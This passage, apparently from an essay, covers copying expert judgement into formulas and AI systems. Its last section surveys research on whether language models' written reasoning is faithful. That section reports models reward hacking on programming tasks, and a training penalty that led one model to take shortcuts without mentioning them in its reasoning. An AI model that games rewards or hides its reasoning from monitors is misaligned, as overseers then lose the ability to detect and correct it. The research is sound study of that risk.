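The best-known evidence for formulas comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which reviewed studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinicians with formal methods of any kind, not just copies of clinicians. The formal methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. More experienced clinicians fared no better against the formulas. Clinicians did relatively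 worse when they also had information from interviews, which counts against the idea that meeting the patient gives them an advantage.

Kahneman and Klein think this review is misinterpreted. Most of the tasks were noisy or very complex, so in their view the review shows that people do worse than formulas in low-validity settings. They think formulas do better there by picking up weak cues and using them consistently. The formulas were still often wrong, just less often than the clinicians, and the studies provided no evidence that clinicians had overlooked a strong, simple cue that the formula had found.

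Karelaia and Hogarth's results slightly complicate this explanation. By the equation, a copy's lead over a judge of given consistency is bigger when outcomes are more predictable, and their data show the same pattern. But in their field studies, judges were less consistent where outcomes were harder to predict (Rₑ and Rₛ correlated at 0.52). Low-validity work may therefore produce more of the inconsistency that a copy removes, even though removing it improves accuracy less.

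### More flexible copies

A neural network trained on enough verdicts can learn that a weapon matters more after an earlier suicide attempt, so it can keep some of the knowledge that a linear model loses. It can't learn from facts that are missing from the record. A flexible model also needs many more cases, or it will fit the expert's random errors as though they were part of the expert's policy. Even Goldberg's models, with just 11 weights, did worse with fewer cases. At the site where the psychologists were most accurate, all 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied when Goldberg built them on all 200 patients, but only 62 percent were when he built them on 33 patients and tested them on the rest.

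Behaviour cloning, the standard way of training a machine on human decisions, can reproduce an expert's inconsistency as well as their skill, depending on how the system chooses its actions. Suppose a nurse calls the doctor for 70 percent of patients with a certain kind of chart. A well-trained model will give "call the doctor" a probability of 0.7 for these patients. If the system always takes the more probable action, it will call for all of them. If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, it will call for about 70 percent of them, as the nurse did.

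The first option seems better if the nurse was just having good and bad days. But perhaps the other 30 percent looked well in a way the chart doesn't show, in which case the system would discard her knowledge and send the doctor to patients who don't need one. The verdicts and charts are the same in both cases, so training on more of them can't show which is true.

A linear copy is easy to inspect because its weights fully explain how it reached its rating. However, it reproduces the expert's judgements without necessarily sharing the process behind them, which is why the psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models "paramorphic".

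### Copying bail judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the idea to a decision with much higher stakes, whether to release defendants or keep them in jail before trial. They studied judges' decisions about several hundred thousand defendants in New York City, where state law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court.

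The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the judges' decisions from the facts on file, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. They estimated that replacing the judges' actual decisions with the predicted ones would have led to better results, and that a second model, trained on what defendants did after release, would have done better still.

Departing from the model's predictions made the judges' decisions worse. Unlike the model, the judges saw the defendants in court. If they had learned something useful there, the departures should have improved their decisions, and C would have been positive. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever led the judges to depart from the predictions, perhaps their mood or the defendant's appearance, was mostly noise.

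The estimate depends on assumptions, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court. Judges may also care about things the law tells them to ignore. A judge who releases a fairly risky defendant so that the person can keep a job has made a prediction error only if risk is all that matters. Still, the result fits what psychologists would expect, because court judges were on Shanteau's list of poor performers and get no feedback on the defendants they jail.

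### Learning from what nurses write down

Nurses do seem to have extra knowledge, and a hospital system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) tries to use it without asking them to explain it. The system estimates every hour how likely a patient is to deteriorate. Nurses who are concerned about a patient "change how they measure the patient," according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*.

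*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) explains how the system detects that change. Hospitals require nurses to record vital signs at set times. A nurse who takes an extra blood pressure at an unusual hour, adds a comment, or withholds a scheduled drug has probably noticed something. The system mostly counts such actions and ignores the values the nurse recorded. It also searches nursing notes for signs of 21 kinds of problem, including "general concern".

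A patient's blood oxygen reading may look normal only because the nurse keeps turning up the oxygen supply. Nurses told the researchers that they write comments on the reading to alert the physician when this happens. A warning score based on the reading alone would miss the problem, but a system that counts comments might catch it.

Rossetti and colleagues tested CONCERN on past records against two widely used scores based on vital signs. A high CONCERN score predicted an event 48 hours away about as well as a high score on either of the others predicted one six hours away. But the events included unplanned transfers to intensive care and calls to the hospital's rapid response team, as well as deaths, cardiac arrests and sepsis. A worried nurse will often chart more and then call the team, so CONCERN may partly have been predicting the nurse's own next steps.

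A randomised trial gives better evidence, because it can show whether fewer patients die. According to the protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the researchers hoped to reduce deaths, cardiac arrests, length of stay, readmissions and unplanned transfers to intensive care. They published the results in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. AMIA, a professional association for medical informatics, reports that across two health systems the risk of death fell by 35.6 percent and the risk of sepsis by 7.5 percent, and that patients went home more than half a day sooner on average. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter, although the researchers had hoped to reduce them. The rise may be how the system helped, if staff moved patients in time.

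The trial tested the whole arrangement, including how doctors and nurses responded to the score, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' intuition and how much from having another alarm. CONCERN's designers trained it to predict what happened to patients, using the nurses' behaviour as evidence, so it isn't a pure copy of the nurses' verdicts. If nurses had tended to worry about the wrong patients, the training would have given their extra measurements little weight, a safeguard that Goldberg's models lacked.

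CONCERN also depends on nurses continuing to watch their patients. Sarah Rossetti, who co-led the research, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system wouldn't work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. It passes a nurse's concern to the rest of the team, but it can't recognise a sick patient if no nurse has worried about them.

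### Errors that survive copying

A model that copies an expert's verdicts removes the mistakes that vary from day to day but keeps the consistent ones. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about the value of some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce those misconceptions. Averaging the verdicts of more judges doesn't help, since it cancels only the errors on which they differ.

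Copying can even make a shared error worse. For example, many of the general practitioners Evans studied said they were less likely to prescribe the cholesterol drug to smokers. A doctor applies such a policy unevenly, so some smokers get the drug anyway. A model of the doctor would give smoking the same weight against prescribing in every case.

Systems that learn from experts' attention can inherit a subtler version of this problem. If nurses check some groups of patients less often, those patients' records will show fewer signs of concern, and a system like CONCERN may rate them as safer than they are. Rossetti and colleagues acknowledge such gaps in hospital care and say they corrected the score for demographic bias.

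A model that copies an expert's verdicts can also rely on facts that accompany those verdicts without being reasons for them. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict from the chart when a nurse will call the doctor. Worried nurses take extra measurements before they call, so the model may learn that a chart with many measurements means "call". It would look excellent when tested on old records. But if the hospital then used it to replace the nurses' monitoring, the extra measurements would stop, and the model would no longer raise alarms. Engineers have met the same problem in driving systems trained on human drivers.

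The usual test, which measures how often the model agrees with the expert on cases it hasn't seen, detects neither problem. Learning the expert's prejudice makes the model agree more often, and a model that relies on extra measurements will keep agreeing as long as the expert is there to take them. Engineers can detect the second problem by removing those measurements and testing again, but only if they already suspect that the model relies on them.

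### Doubts about expert labels

Developers who train a model on experts' answers usually call those answers the ground truth. For some questions, such as whether a news summary is neutral, there may never be a better record of the correct answer.

Goldfarb and colleagues train automated graders for AI models on experts' labels. Two experts rating the neutrality of answers about the news agreed at 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated grader scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a different measure that also has a maximum of 1. When experts disagree, a senior expert settles the label. Deeper disagreements go to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree. This gives each answer one label, but the grader then learns from a narrow majority as though it had been unanimous.

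For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf watched managers at a major American hospital evaluate five AI tools for radiology. Qualified experts had labeled the training and testing data, and the reported accuracy of every tool was impressive. When the managers tried the tools in practice, none of the five met their expectations.

When the managers looked for the cause, they found that the labels were much less certain than the accuracy figures implied. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish experts' know-what, which a label can record, from their know-how, what they do to cope with uncertainty. A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a scan might compare it with last year's scan or telephone the physician who ordered it. The label records only "tumour" or "no tumour". A tool trained on such labels learns to give the radiologist's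 answer, but not how to find out more when the scan is inconclusive.

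## Copying the expert's reasoning

A system that followed an expert's own steps could explain a decision by listing those steps. Engineers have tried to capture them by interviewing experts, inferring the steps from people's choices and, more recently, training models on written explanations. Some of the resulting systems make good decisions, but it is much harder to show that they use the expert's reasoning to make them.

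### Expert systems and the Dreyfus objection

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections. They turned specialists' judgement into if-then rules, so the program could explain its advice by showing the rules it had applied.

MYCIN chose treatments about as well as medical faculty did in a blinded test. *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes how eight specialists judged the treatments that MYCIN and nine people had chosen for ten cases of meningitis. The specialists rated 65 percent of MYCIN's choices acceptable. The ratings for five members of the medical faculty ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 percent, according to LIMSWiki, an online reference on laboratory computing. Eight specialists judging ten cases made 80 judgements of each prescriber, so MYCIN beat the best of the five by only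 two judgements.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought that programs of this kind would always be limited. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986) argue that the programs' designers misunderstood expertise, which the brothers describe as the last of five stages in learning a skill. Beginners follow rules, but experts respond directly to the particular situation. An expert who recites rules for an engineer may therefore be describing rules she stopped using years ago. In a lecture, Dreyfus (1998) added that expertise may consist of so many special cases that the engineer would never finish collecting rules. Dreyfus says in a paper on medical expertise that experts do deliberate when they have time, but to improve their intuition rather than replace it.

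*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* takes the strongest form of this view, that rules can't produce systems as good as experts. MYCIN's result counts against that claim. But the test used written cases, and choosing a drug from a written summary may be the part of a doctor's work that suits rules best.

Dreyfus's example in the lecture was a checkers program that still lost to experts after 35 years of work on its rules. Programs have since become better than every human player, mainly by searching far ahead. That history supports the brothers' doubts about experts' rules, but not a general doubt about machines.

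The five stages also rest on descriptions of how it feels to become skilled. An expert who applied a rule without noticing it would feel much the same as one who applied no rule. So the brothers give a good reason to distrust interviews, but they don't show that no rule could describe what experts do. Researchers can look for such rules in people's decisions.

### Inferring rules from choices

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* describes a way to copy a person's reasoning when they choose between two kidney patients. The model first edits each fact about each patient, for example by ignoring it, turning it into a yes or no, or shrinking large differences. It then combines the edited facts to choose a patient. The researchers' program learns the editing rules from one person's choices, so the researchers don't have to write them.

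A person choosing between two patients might consider how many dependants each has and how many years of life each would gain. If only one patient has dependants, the person chooses that patient. Otherwise, the person chooses whoever would gain more years. When one patient has one dependant and the other has four, the person treats them as tied on dependants and decides by years gained. A linear model adds points for every dependant, so it would score the patient with four higher on that factor.

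A linear model can still agree with the person most of the time. If patients have zero, one or four dependants and stand to gain 10, 20 or 30 years, there are nine kinds of patient and 36 possible pairs. A linear model that gives 2.5 points per dependant and one point per decade gained agrees with the person on 30 of them. In each of the other six pairs, one patient has one dependant and the other has four. The model always gives a higher score to the patient with four. The person chooses the patient with one dependant in the three pairs where that patient would gain more years, and has no preference in the three where the years are equal.

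If no patient in the hospital's records had more than one dependant, the linear model would match the person's choice on every pair, even though the person wants to avoid leaving dependants without support and the model only counts them. A two-stage model can represent the person's view, because its editing rule can give one dependant and four dependants the same score.

Cousins and colleagues derive this kind of model from axioms, which are assumptions about how a consistent person chooses. Let H(A, B) be the probability that the person gives the kidney to patient A rather than patient B. The main axioms are:

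- **Complementarity.** The order of the patients makes no difference, so H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A).
- **Weak transitivity.** Anyone who knows H(A, B) and H(B, C) can calculate H(A, C).
- **Noninteractive compositionality.** If two facts about a patient change, anyone who knows the effect of each change alone can calculate the effect of both together.

A further, technical axiom says that for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some possible rival against whom the person would choose that patient with that probability. Anyone who satisfies all four chooses as if they scored each fact separately and added up the scores:

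H(A, B) = σ([h₁(a₁) + … + hₖ(aₖ)] − [h₁(b₁) + … + hₖ(bₖ)])

Here a₁ is the first fact about patient A, h₁ is the editing rule for that fact, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between the two totals into a probability. Equal totals give 0.5, and with the most common curve, a lead of one point gives about 0.73. A looser version of the third axiom lets one fact change how the person edits the others. For example, years of life might count only for patients without dependants.

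A model can match an expert's choices without following the expert's reasoning. The kidney doctor considers years of life only when the five-year rule doesn't settle the matter. A model could make all the same choices by adding up scores every time, with a very large score for waiting more than five years and small scores for years of life. The two-stage model can therefore identify which facts count and where the thresholds lie without identifying the order in which the doctor considers those facts.

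### How well the two-stage model predicts

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on choices from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants. In the first, the patients differed in dependants, decades of life to gain, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. In the second, they differed in elderly dependants, years of life to gain, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Participants had made an average of more than 300 usable choices each. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person, using 70 percent of that person's choices, and tested it on the rest. They also tested the model on five simulated people whose rules they had written.

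| Model | First study: choices predicted | Second study: choices predicted | Simulated people: choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model was at most one point more accurate than logistic regression at predicting real people's decisions. So a model need not lose accuracy by reasoning in a human way. But its accuracy gives us almost no reason to think these people used editing rules, since logistic regression, which has no such rules, predicted their decisions about as well.

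The simulated people provide better evidence because the researchers knew what rules these people followed. One simulated person gave a point to the patient with more years to gain, a point for having any dependants and a point for having waited more than six years, with some random variation. The two-stage model found the jumps at the first dependant and at six years, neither of which was easy to see in the logistic regression or the decision tree. However, most of the rules the researchers chose were of a kind that the model can represent.

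The one simulated person for whom the two-stage model had no advantage counted how many facts favoured each patient. That rule is easy to follow, but it can produce circular preferences. Suppose patient A ranks first on years of life, second on waiting time and third on dependants, patient B ranks second, third and first, and patient C ranks third, first and second. A then beats B on two facts out of three, B beats C, and C beats A. No system that gives each patient a single total score can reproduce this, because A's total can't be higher than B's while B's is higher than C's and C's is higher than A's. Counting facts is a natural way for people to decide, but it can violate the weak transitivity axiom.

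According to the model, P4, a real participant, seemed to give a first dependant much more weight than a second, to give past crimes hardly any, and to count extra decades of life only when the patient had no dependants. The model predicted 78 percent of P4's choices, compared with 76 percent for logistic regression. Only P4 could say whether this description seemed right, and Cousins and colleagues leave studies that ask participants this for future work.

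### What people said about choosing

Interviews suggest that some people think about kidney patients in roughly this way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the American public to imagine sitting on a hospital committee and to talk through three choices between patients. Half used thresholds or otherwise departed from a linear scale. Three treated dependants as a yes-or-no question. One of these three saw the matter as "more binary", saying that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent.

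They also differed in other ways. Some used thresholds, ignoring small differences such as two years on the waiting list. When the choice was hard, some decided by the single fact they thought most important, while others gave each patient points. A linear model would suit some of those who gave points, but not those who used thresholds.

The interviews also show that such reasoning can be unsettled. While explaining their views, four people changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgements. Most said they did something close to weighing up the facts, but they could give only relative weights. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

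The interview may have prompted some of the reasoning. The interviewers told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and several people then said that waiting time mattered only once it reached that range. An engineer who copied this threshold would partly be copying the interviewers' briefing.

All of this evidence is self-reported and may be inaccurate. It also comes from people with no practice at allocating kidneys. The Dreyfus brothers would expect beginners to follow rules, so the interviews barely test their objection. The reasoning of a transplant surgeon with 20 years' experience might be much harder to describe.

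### Driving models trained on reasons

An engineer can skip the search for rules and train a model on many decisions, each paired with a written reason, so that it learns to produce both. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a driving model trained this way. The model writes a short explanation, such as that the car is nudging right to avoid construction barriers, and then plans the car's path for the next six seconds.

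Annotators who never spoke to the drivers reconstructed the reasons in its training data from video. They watched the two seconds before a decision and listed what could have caused it. They then watched the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a reason linking the causes to that action. Restricting the causes to the first two seconds kept them from citing events the driver couldn't yet have seen. AI models such as GPT-5 did most of this work, and people did a small part.

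Training on the reasons improved the driving anyway. NVIDIA compared the model with a version trained on the same scenes without reasons. Each version proposed six paths, and NVIDIA measured the average distance between the closest one and the path the human driver took. Training on reasons reduced this distance from 0.99 metres to 0.87 in challenging scenes, and from 0.83 to 0.79 in more ordinary ones. A third version, trained to name its manoeuvres but not to give reasons for them, reached 0.93 in the challenging scenes. About half of the improvement there may therefore have come from naming the manoeuvre rather than from giving a reason for it.

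NVIDIA also tested both models on 75 difficult scenes in a simulator. The model with reasons drove off the road in 11 percent of them, compared with 17 percent for the model without. It came too close to other road users in 3 percent, compared with 4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

When NVIDIA first tried to improve its driving model's explanations, they became less consistent with the paths the model planned. Another AI model graded each explanation from 0 to 5 by how well it matched the one in the training data, and NVIDIA rewarded the driving model for high grades. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the consistency score fell from 0.62 to 0.53 and the paths became slightly less accurate. When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency, that score rose to 0.85 and the paths became more accurate than they had been at the start.

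A driving model's planned path can match its explanation without depending on it. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, rewrote the explanations of four driving models and measured how far the planned paths moved. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, responded most, but changing its stated decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking its cameras did. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found even less influence. When it inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration, the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the models had their camera images or a record of the car's recent motion.

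Manalu and colleagues also found that when Alpamayo-1.5's explanation included a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This may exaggerate the problem, because they looked only at where the path ended. A car that moved right around a parked truck, as its explanation described, and then followed a bend to the left would be counted as a mismatch. Another model, AutoVLA, had a path that matched the direction in its explanation in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but changing the content of its explanations had little effect on its path.

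Training a model on reasons might help even if it doesn't use them as a person would. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that models trained on reasoning about alternative actions made fewer sideways manoeuvres, but showed no meaningful change in which parts of the scene they attended to. The training seems to have changed the models' behaviour more than their understanding of why a manoeuvre is right. That may be enough for a developer who only wants safer driving, but cognitively aligned AI has to decide for the reasons it gives.

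### Actual, stated and endorsed reasoning

An engineer who could recover all of an expert's reasoning would still have to decide which version to copy. The hiring manager claims to value educational diversity but favours graduates of elite universities, so a system could copy either the manager's stated reasoning or the actual reasoning. Keswani and colleagues would copy whichever reasoning the manager endorses, so their system would ask the manager whether to change the model or the decision.

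The engineer should first check whether the conflict is real. Perhaps the elite graduates also submitted better work samples, and the model attributed the samples' effect to the university because the samples were missing from its data. Showing the manager applications that differ only in the university would help settle this.

If the conflict is real, the manager might defend the preference by saying that elite graduates have done better in the job, which the company can check. Or the manager might be embarrassed and ask the system to stop applying it. Keswani and colleagues suggest raising such conflicts in a safe, anonymous setting, so that people don't become defensive, and letting them mark reasoning they want the system to avoid, such as shortcuts they take when tired. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on how best to do this.

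A model fitted only to choices can also idealise how people decide. Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe how people would decide without constraints, and that real people sometimes break them. Their model therefore can't copy someone who tends to pick whichever patient appears on the left, which is probably a good thing. It also can't copy the person who counts facts and ends up with circular preferences, though that person might be quite happy with the method.

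On questions of fact, an expert's endorsement is a poor guide to which reasoning an AI should copy. Suppose a neonatal nurse raises the alarm because of signs that contradict her textbook, and she is usually right. If someone showed her the conflict, she might side with the textbook. A system that followed her considered view would then miss sick infants, so her actual reasoning is the better model. For the doctors who said they considered family history but mostly didn't, the stated policy might be better than the actual one. In both cases, a hospital should prefer whichever reasoning leads to better outcomes for patients, whether or not the expert endorses it.

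When the question is about values, outcomes can't settle it, and endorsed reasoning has the best claim to be copied, because otherwise who gets a kidney could depend on a physician's passing mood or unexamined habit. But endorsed reasoning is also the hardest to discover. Nobody can observe what a physician would think if calm and fully informed, so the engineer has to ask, and the answer may depend on when and how. The interviewee who rejected working hours and later used them had thought for longer the second time, but was also looking for a way out of a hard choice. Either answer could be the endorsed one. Asking again on another day would at least show which view lasts.

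A decision-maker's endorsement may not be enough, either, when the decision affects other people. A manager could calmly endorse a preference that the company or the law forbids. Keswani and colleagues note that many users would reject reasoning that relies on gender or ethnicity in ways that reinforce inequality, even if it predicted better.

Many high-stakes decisions depend on both facts and values, which an engineer can sometimes separate. A hospital could forecast how long each patient would live with a new kidney, using whichever method has proved most accurate, and ask physicians only how to weigh extra years against a longer wait. If a physician passes over the patient who would gain more years, a model trained on verdicts alone can't distinguish a misjudgment of the years from a decision to give the longer wait more weight.

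## Whether a language model's written reasoning is the reasoning it used

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text is accurate, it could show a hospital why a model recommended that a doctor see a patient, which experts often can't explain about their own decisions. But the text may have little to do with the answer. For example, the driving models in earlier experiments hardly changed their planned paths when researchers rewrote their explanations.

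Researchers call a model's step-by-step written reasoning a chain of thought. It is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. This is different from being correct, since a model can accurately describe the bad reasoning it used, or give a right answer with an invented reason. In recent experiments, chains of thought were generally more faithful on hard problems than on easy ones, where the model had often settled on an answer before it began to write.

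### What written reasoning does

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. Each word then becomes part of its input, so writing out the steps lets it do a longer calculation, much as paper helps a person multiply large numbers. The written steps can therefore help produce an answer, but they can also accompany an answer the model had already reached, or lead it from a right answer to a wrong one.

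Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question, with and without written reasoning. They also tried to predict each model's final answer from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, just before it started to reason. Three of their 20 combinations of model and task show how much the role of reasoning can vary. In the last column, 0.5 means the prediction was no better than chance and 1 means it was perfect.

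| Task and model | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | How predictable the answer was beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 72% | 83% | 0.69 |
| Judging social behaviour (Qwen 2.5 3B) | 88% | 87% | 0.998 |
| Spotting anachronisms (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | 78% | 67% | 0.988 |

On the logic puzzles, the model seems to have worked out many of its answers as it wrote. On the social questions, it had almost always settled on an answer beforehand, and the reasoning made no real difference. The results on the anachronisms are harder to interpret, because accuracy fell by ten points when the model reasoned, yet its final answers were predictable before it wrote anything. The prompt asking for reasoning may therefore have lowered accuracy more than the reasoning itself did.

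### Reasoning for show

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which have 671 billion and 120 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and tried to identify the final answer from each successive part of the reasoning, in three ways:

- **Probe.** They trained a small program to read the final answer from the model's activations.
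- **Forced answer.** They cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option immediately.
- **Reader.** They gave the text so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which answer the first model had settled on, if any.

Suppose the probe can identify the answer after one paragraph but the reader can't until the tenth. For nine paragraphs, the model writes as though the question were open when its answer is largely settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

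They compared mostly recall questions from 57 subjects with graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions that take several steps to solve. They calculated how quickly each method's accuracy improved as the reasoning went on, then took the gap between the probe's rate and the reader's. The gap is large if the probe starts out accurate and barely improves while the reader starts far less accurate and catches up. It is close to zero if both improve at about the same rate.

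| Model | Gap on recall questions | Gap on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

These figures are differences between rates of improvement, so 0.417 doesn't mean the probe was 42 points more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have reasoned mostly for show on the recall questions and to have worked out its answers in writing on the science questions. The contrast is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose gap on the science questions was still about half its gap on the recall questions. Forced answers gave a similar pattern to the probe.

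One of the recall questions asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence never changed. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish.

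Much of this text was unnecessary for getting the answer, even on hard problems. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent and used the probe's answer. On recall questions, this kept 97 percent of the model's accuracy and cut 68 percent of the text. On the harder science questions, stopping at 80 percent confidence also kept 97 percent of the accuracy and cut half the text.

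Reasoning can be genuine even when it doesn't change the answer. When Klein's fire commanders imagined carrying out their first option and found no problem, they went ahead with it. A probe would have found their final decision before the test, even though the test could have changed it. To tell a real check from a performance, we need to know whether the answer changes when the check finds a problem.

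A language model's written reasoning is sometimes the reasoning it used. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict what a line of code would print in Python 3. A probe of its activations at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. After the model had gone through the options, the probe's confidence in that answer was 90 percent. The model then wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

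Boppana and colleagues also looked at every place where the text appeared to change course, such as a sudden realisation or a decision to reconsider. According to their abstract, these occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. Their figures for DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions show a weaker pattern. Such moments made up 4.5 percent of the steps in responses where the probe's confidence was low at some point, and 2.0 percent where it was high throughout. The timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write that it was reconsidering after its activations had shifted, at least on recall questions, while GPT-OSS tended to write it before. An apparent change of mind is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but it may not mark the point where the answer changed.

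Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family had more of their answers settled at the start, perhaps because a question is easier for a model that knows more. Human experts similarly recognize what novices have to work out step by step. If this explanation is right, a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its decisions on a task as the model gets better at that task.

### Reasons for an answer already chosen

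Cox and colleagues tested whether the early answer in their small models influenced the final answer or only predicted it. They shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with "yes" or "no" and changed nothing else. This often reversed the model's answer, and more often than equally large shifts in random directions did.

The models then wrote reasons for the answers the researchers had forced on them. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When Cox and colleagues pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, a model stated true facts and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. A reader could catch either failure by checking the facts and the logic, but would have more trouble when a false premise is obscure.

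Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed no more than a fifth of the answers. But when they inserted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half its answers on the anachronisms task, where reasoning gave most of the models little or no benefit. So a model may follow bad reasoning that someone else supplies even when it doesn't need its own. An experiment that only rewrites the reasoning could easily make the reasoning look more important than it normally is.

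These were older models with at most nine billion parameters. Reversing answers worked much less well when Cox and colleagues tried it on a model trained to reason at length. The experiment shows that a language model can invent reasons for an answer, but not how often today's large models do so without interference.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used a more natural kind of interference, a hint such as a remark that an expert had chosen option A. They asked three models, with four to eight billion parameters, the same multiple-choice questions with and without the hint. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had influenced it. They then excluded the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint and looked for signs of its influence in the models' activations in the remaining cases.

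Before the models had written anything, a probe could predict moderately well which of them would follow the hint, scoring between 0.65 and 0.82 on the scale in Cox's table. After the models had finished reasoning, a probe was better at detecting the hint's influence than GPT-5 nano, which read the whole text. GPT-5 nano is a small, cheap model, so a stronger one might do better, but not by much if the text contains no trace of the hint.

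Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked how accurately a probe could identify which option the hint had favoured. For one model, the probe's accuracy was 99 percent at the start of the reasoning, fell to about the 25 percent expected by chance in the middle, and recovered to 95 percent near the end. The hint apparently began to influence the model again as it approached its answer, though the text never mentioned the hint.

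The same thing could happen when a patient's notes include a consultant's opinion. A diagnostic model might adopt that opinion and then write an argument based only on the symptoms. Deferring to the consultant could be sensible, but hospital staff would mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

### What a reader can still learn

Written reasoning can reveal a good deal even when it is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, describes models that cheated on programming tasks by earning the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. A second language model that read the chain of thought could be far better at catching the cheating than one that saw only the actions and final output. This second model could be weaker than the one it monitored.

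In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers combine monitoring of a model's written reasoning with other safety methods. They acknowledge that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and warn that it may be fragile, because development decisions could make the model's reasoning less revealing.

Google later did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26 percent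 more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. Someone who read only the chain of thought in the first run would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of that run, so its chain of thought was much less reliable but still of some use.

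A hospital could make the same mistake deliberately by penalizing a model whenever its reasoning mentions something improper, such as whether the patient has good insurance. The model might stop using that fact, or it might only stop mentioning it, and the hospital couldn't tell which from the reasoning. Rewarding explanations that sound right carries a similar risk, as NVIDIA found with its driving model.

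Written reasoning may also become less informative without any penalty, because newer models can do more without it. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Reasoning Theater* tested models from 2025, so current models may not need to work out the answers to its hard science questions in writing.

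### When reasoning makes answers worse

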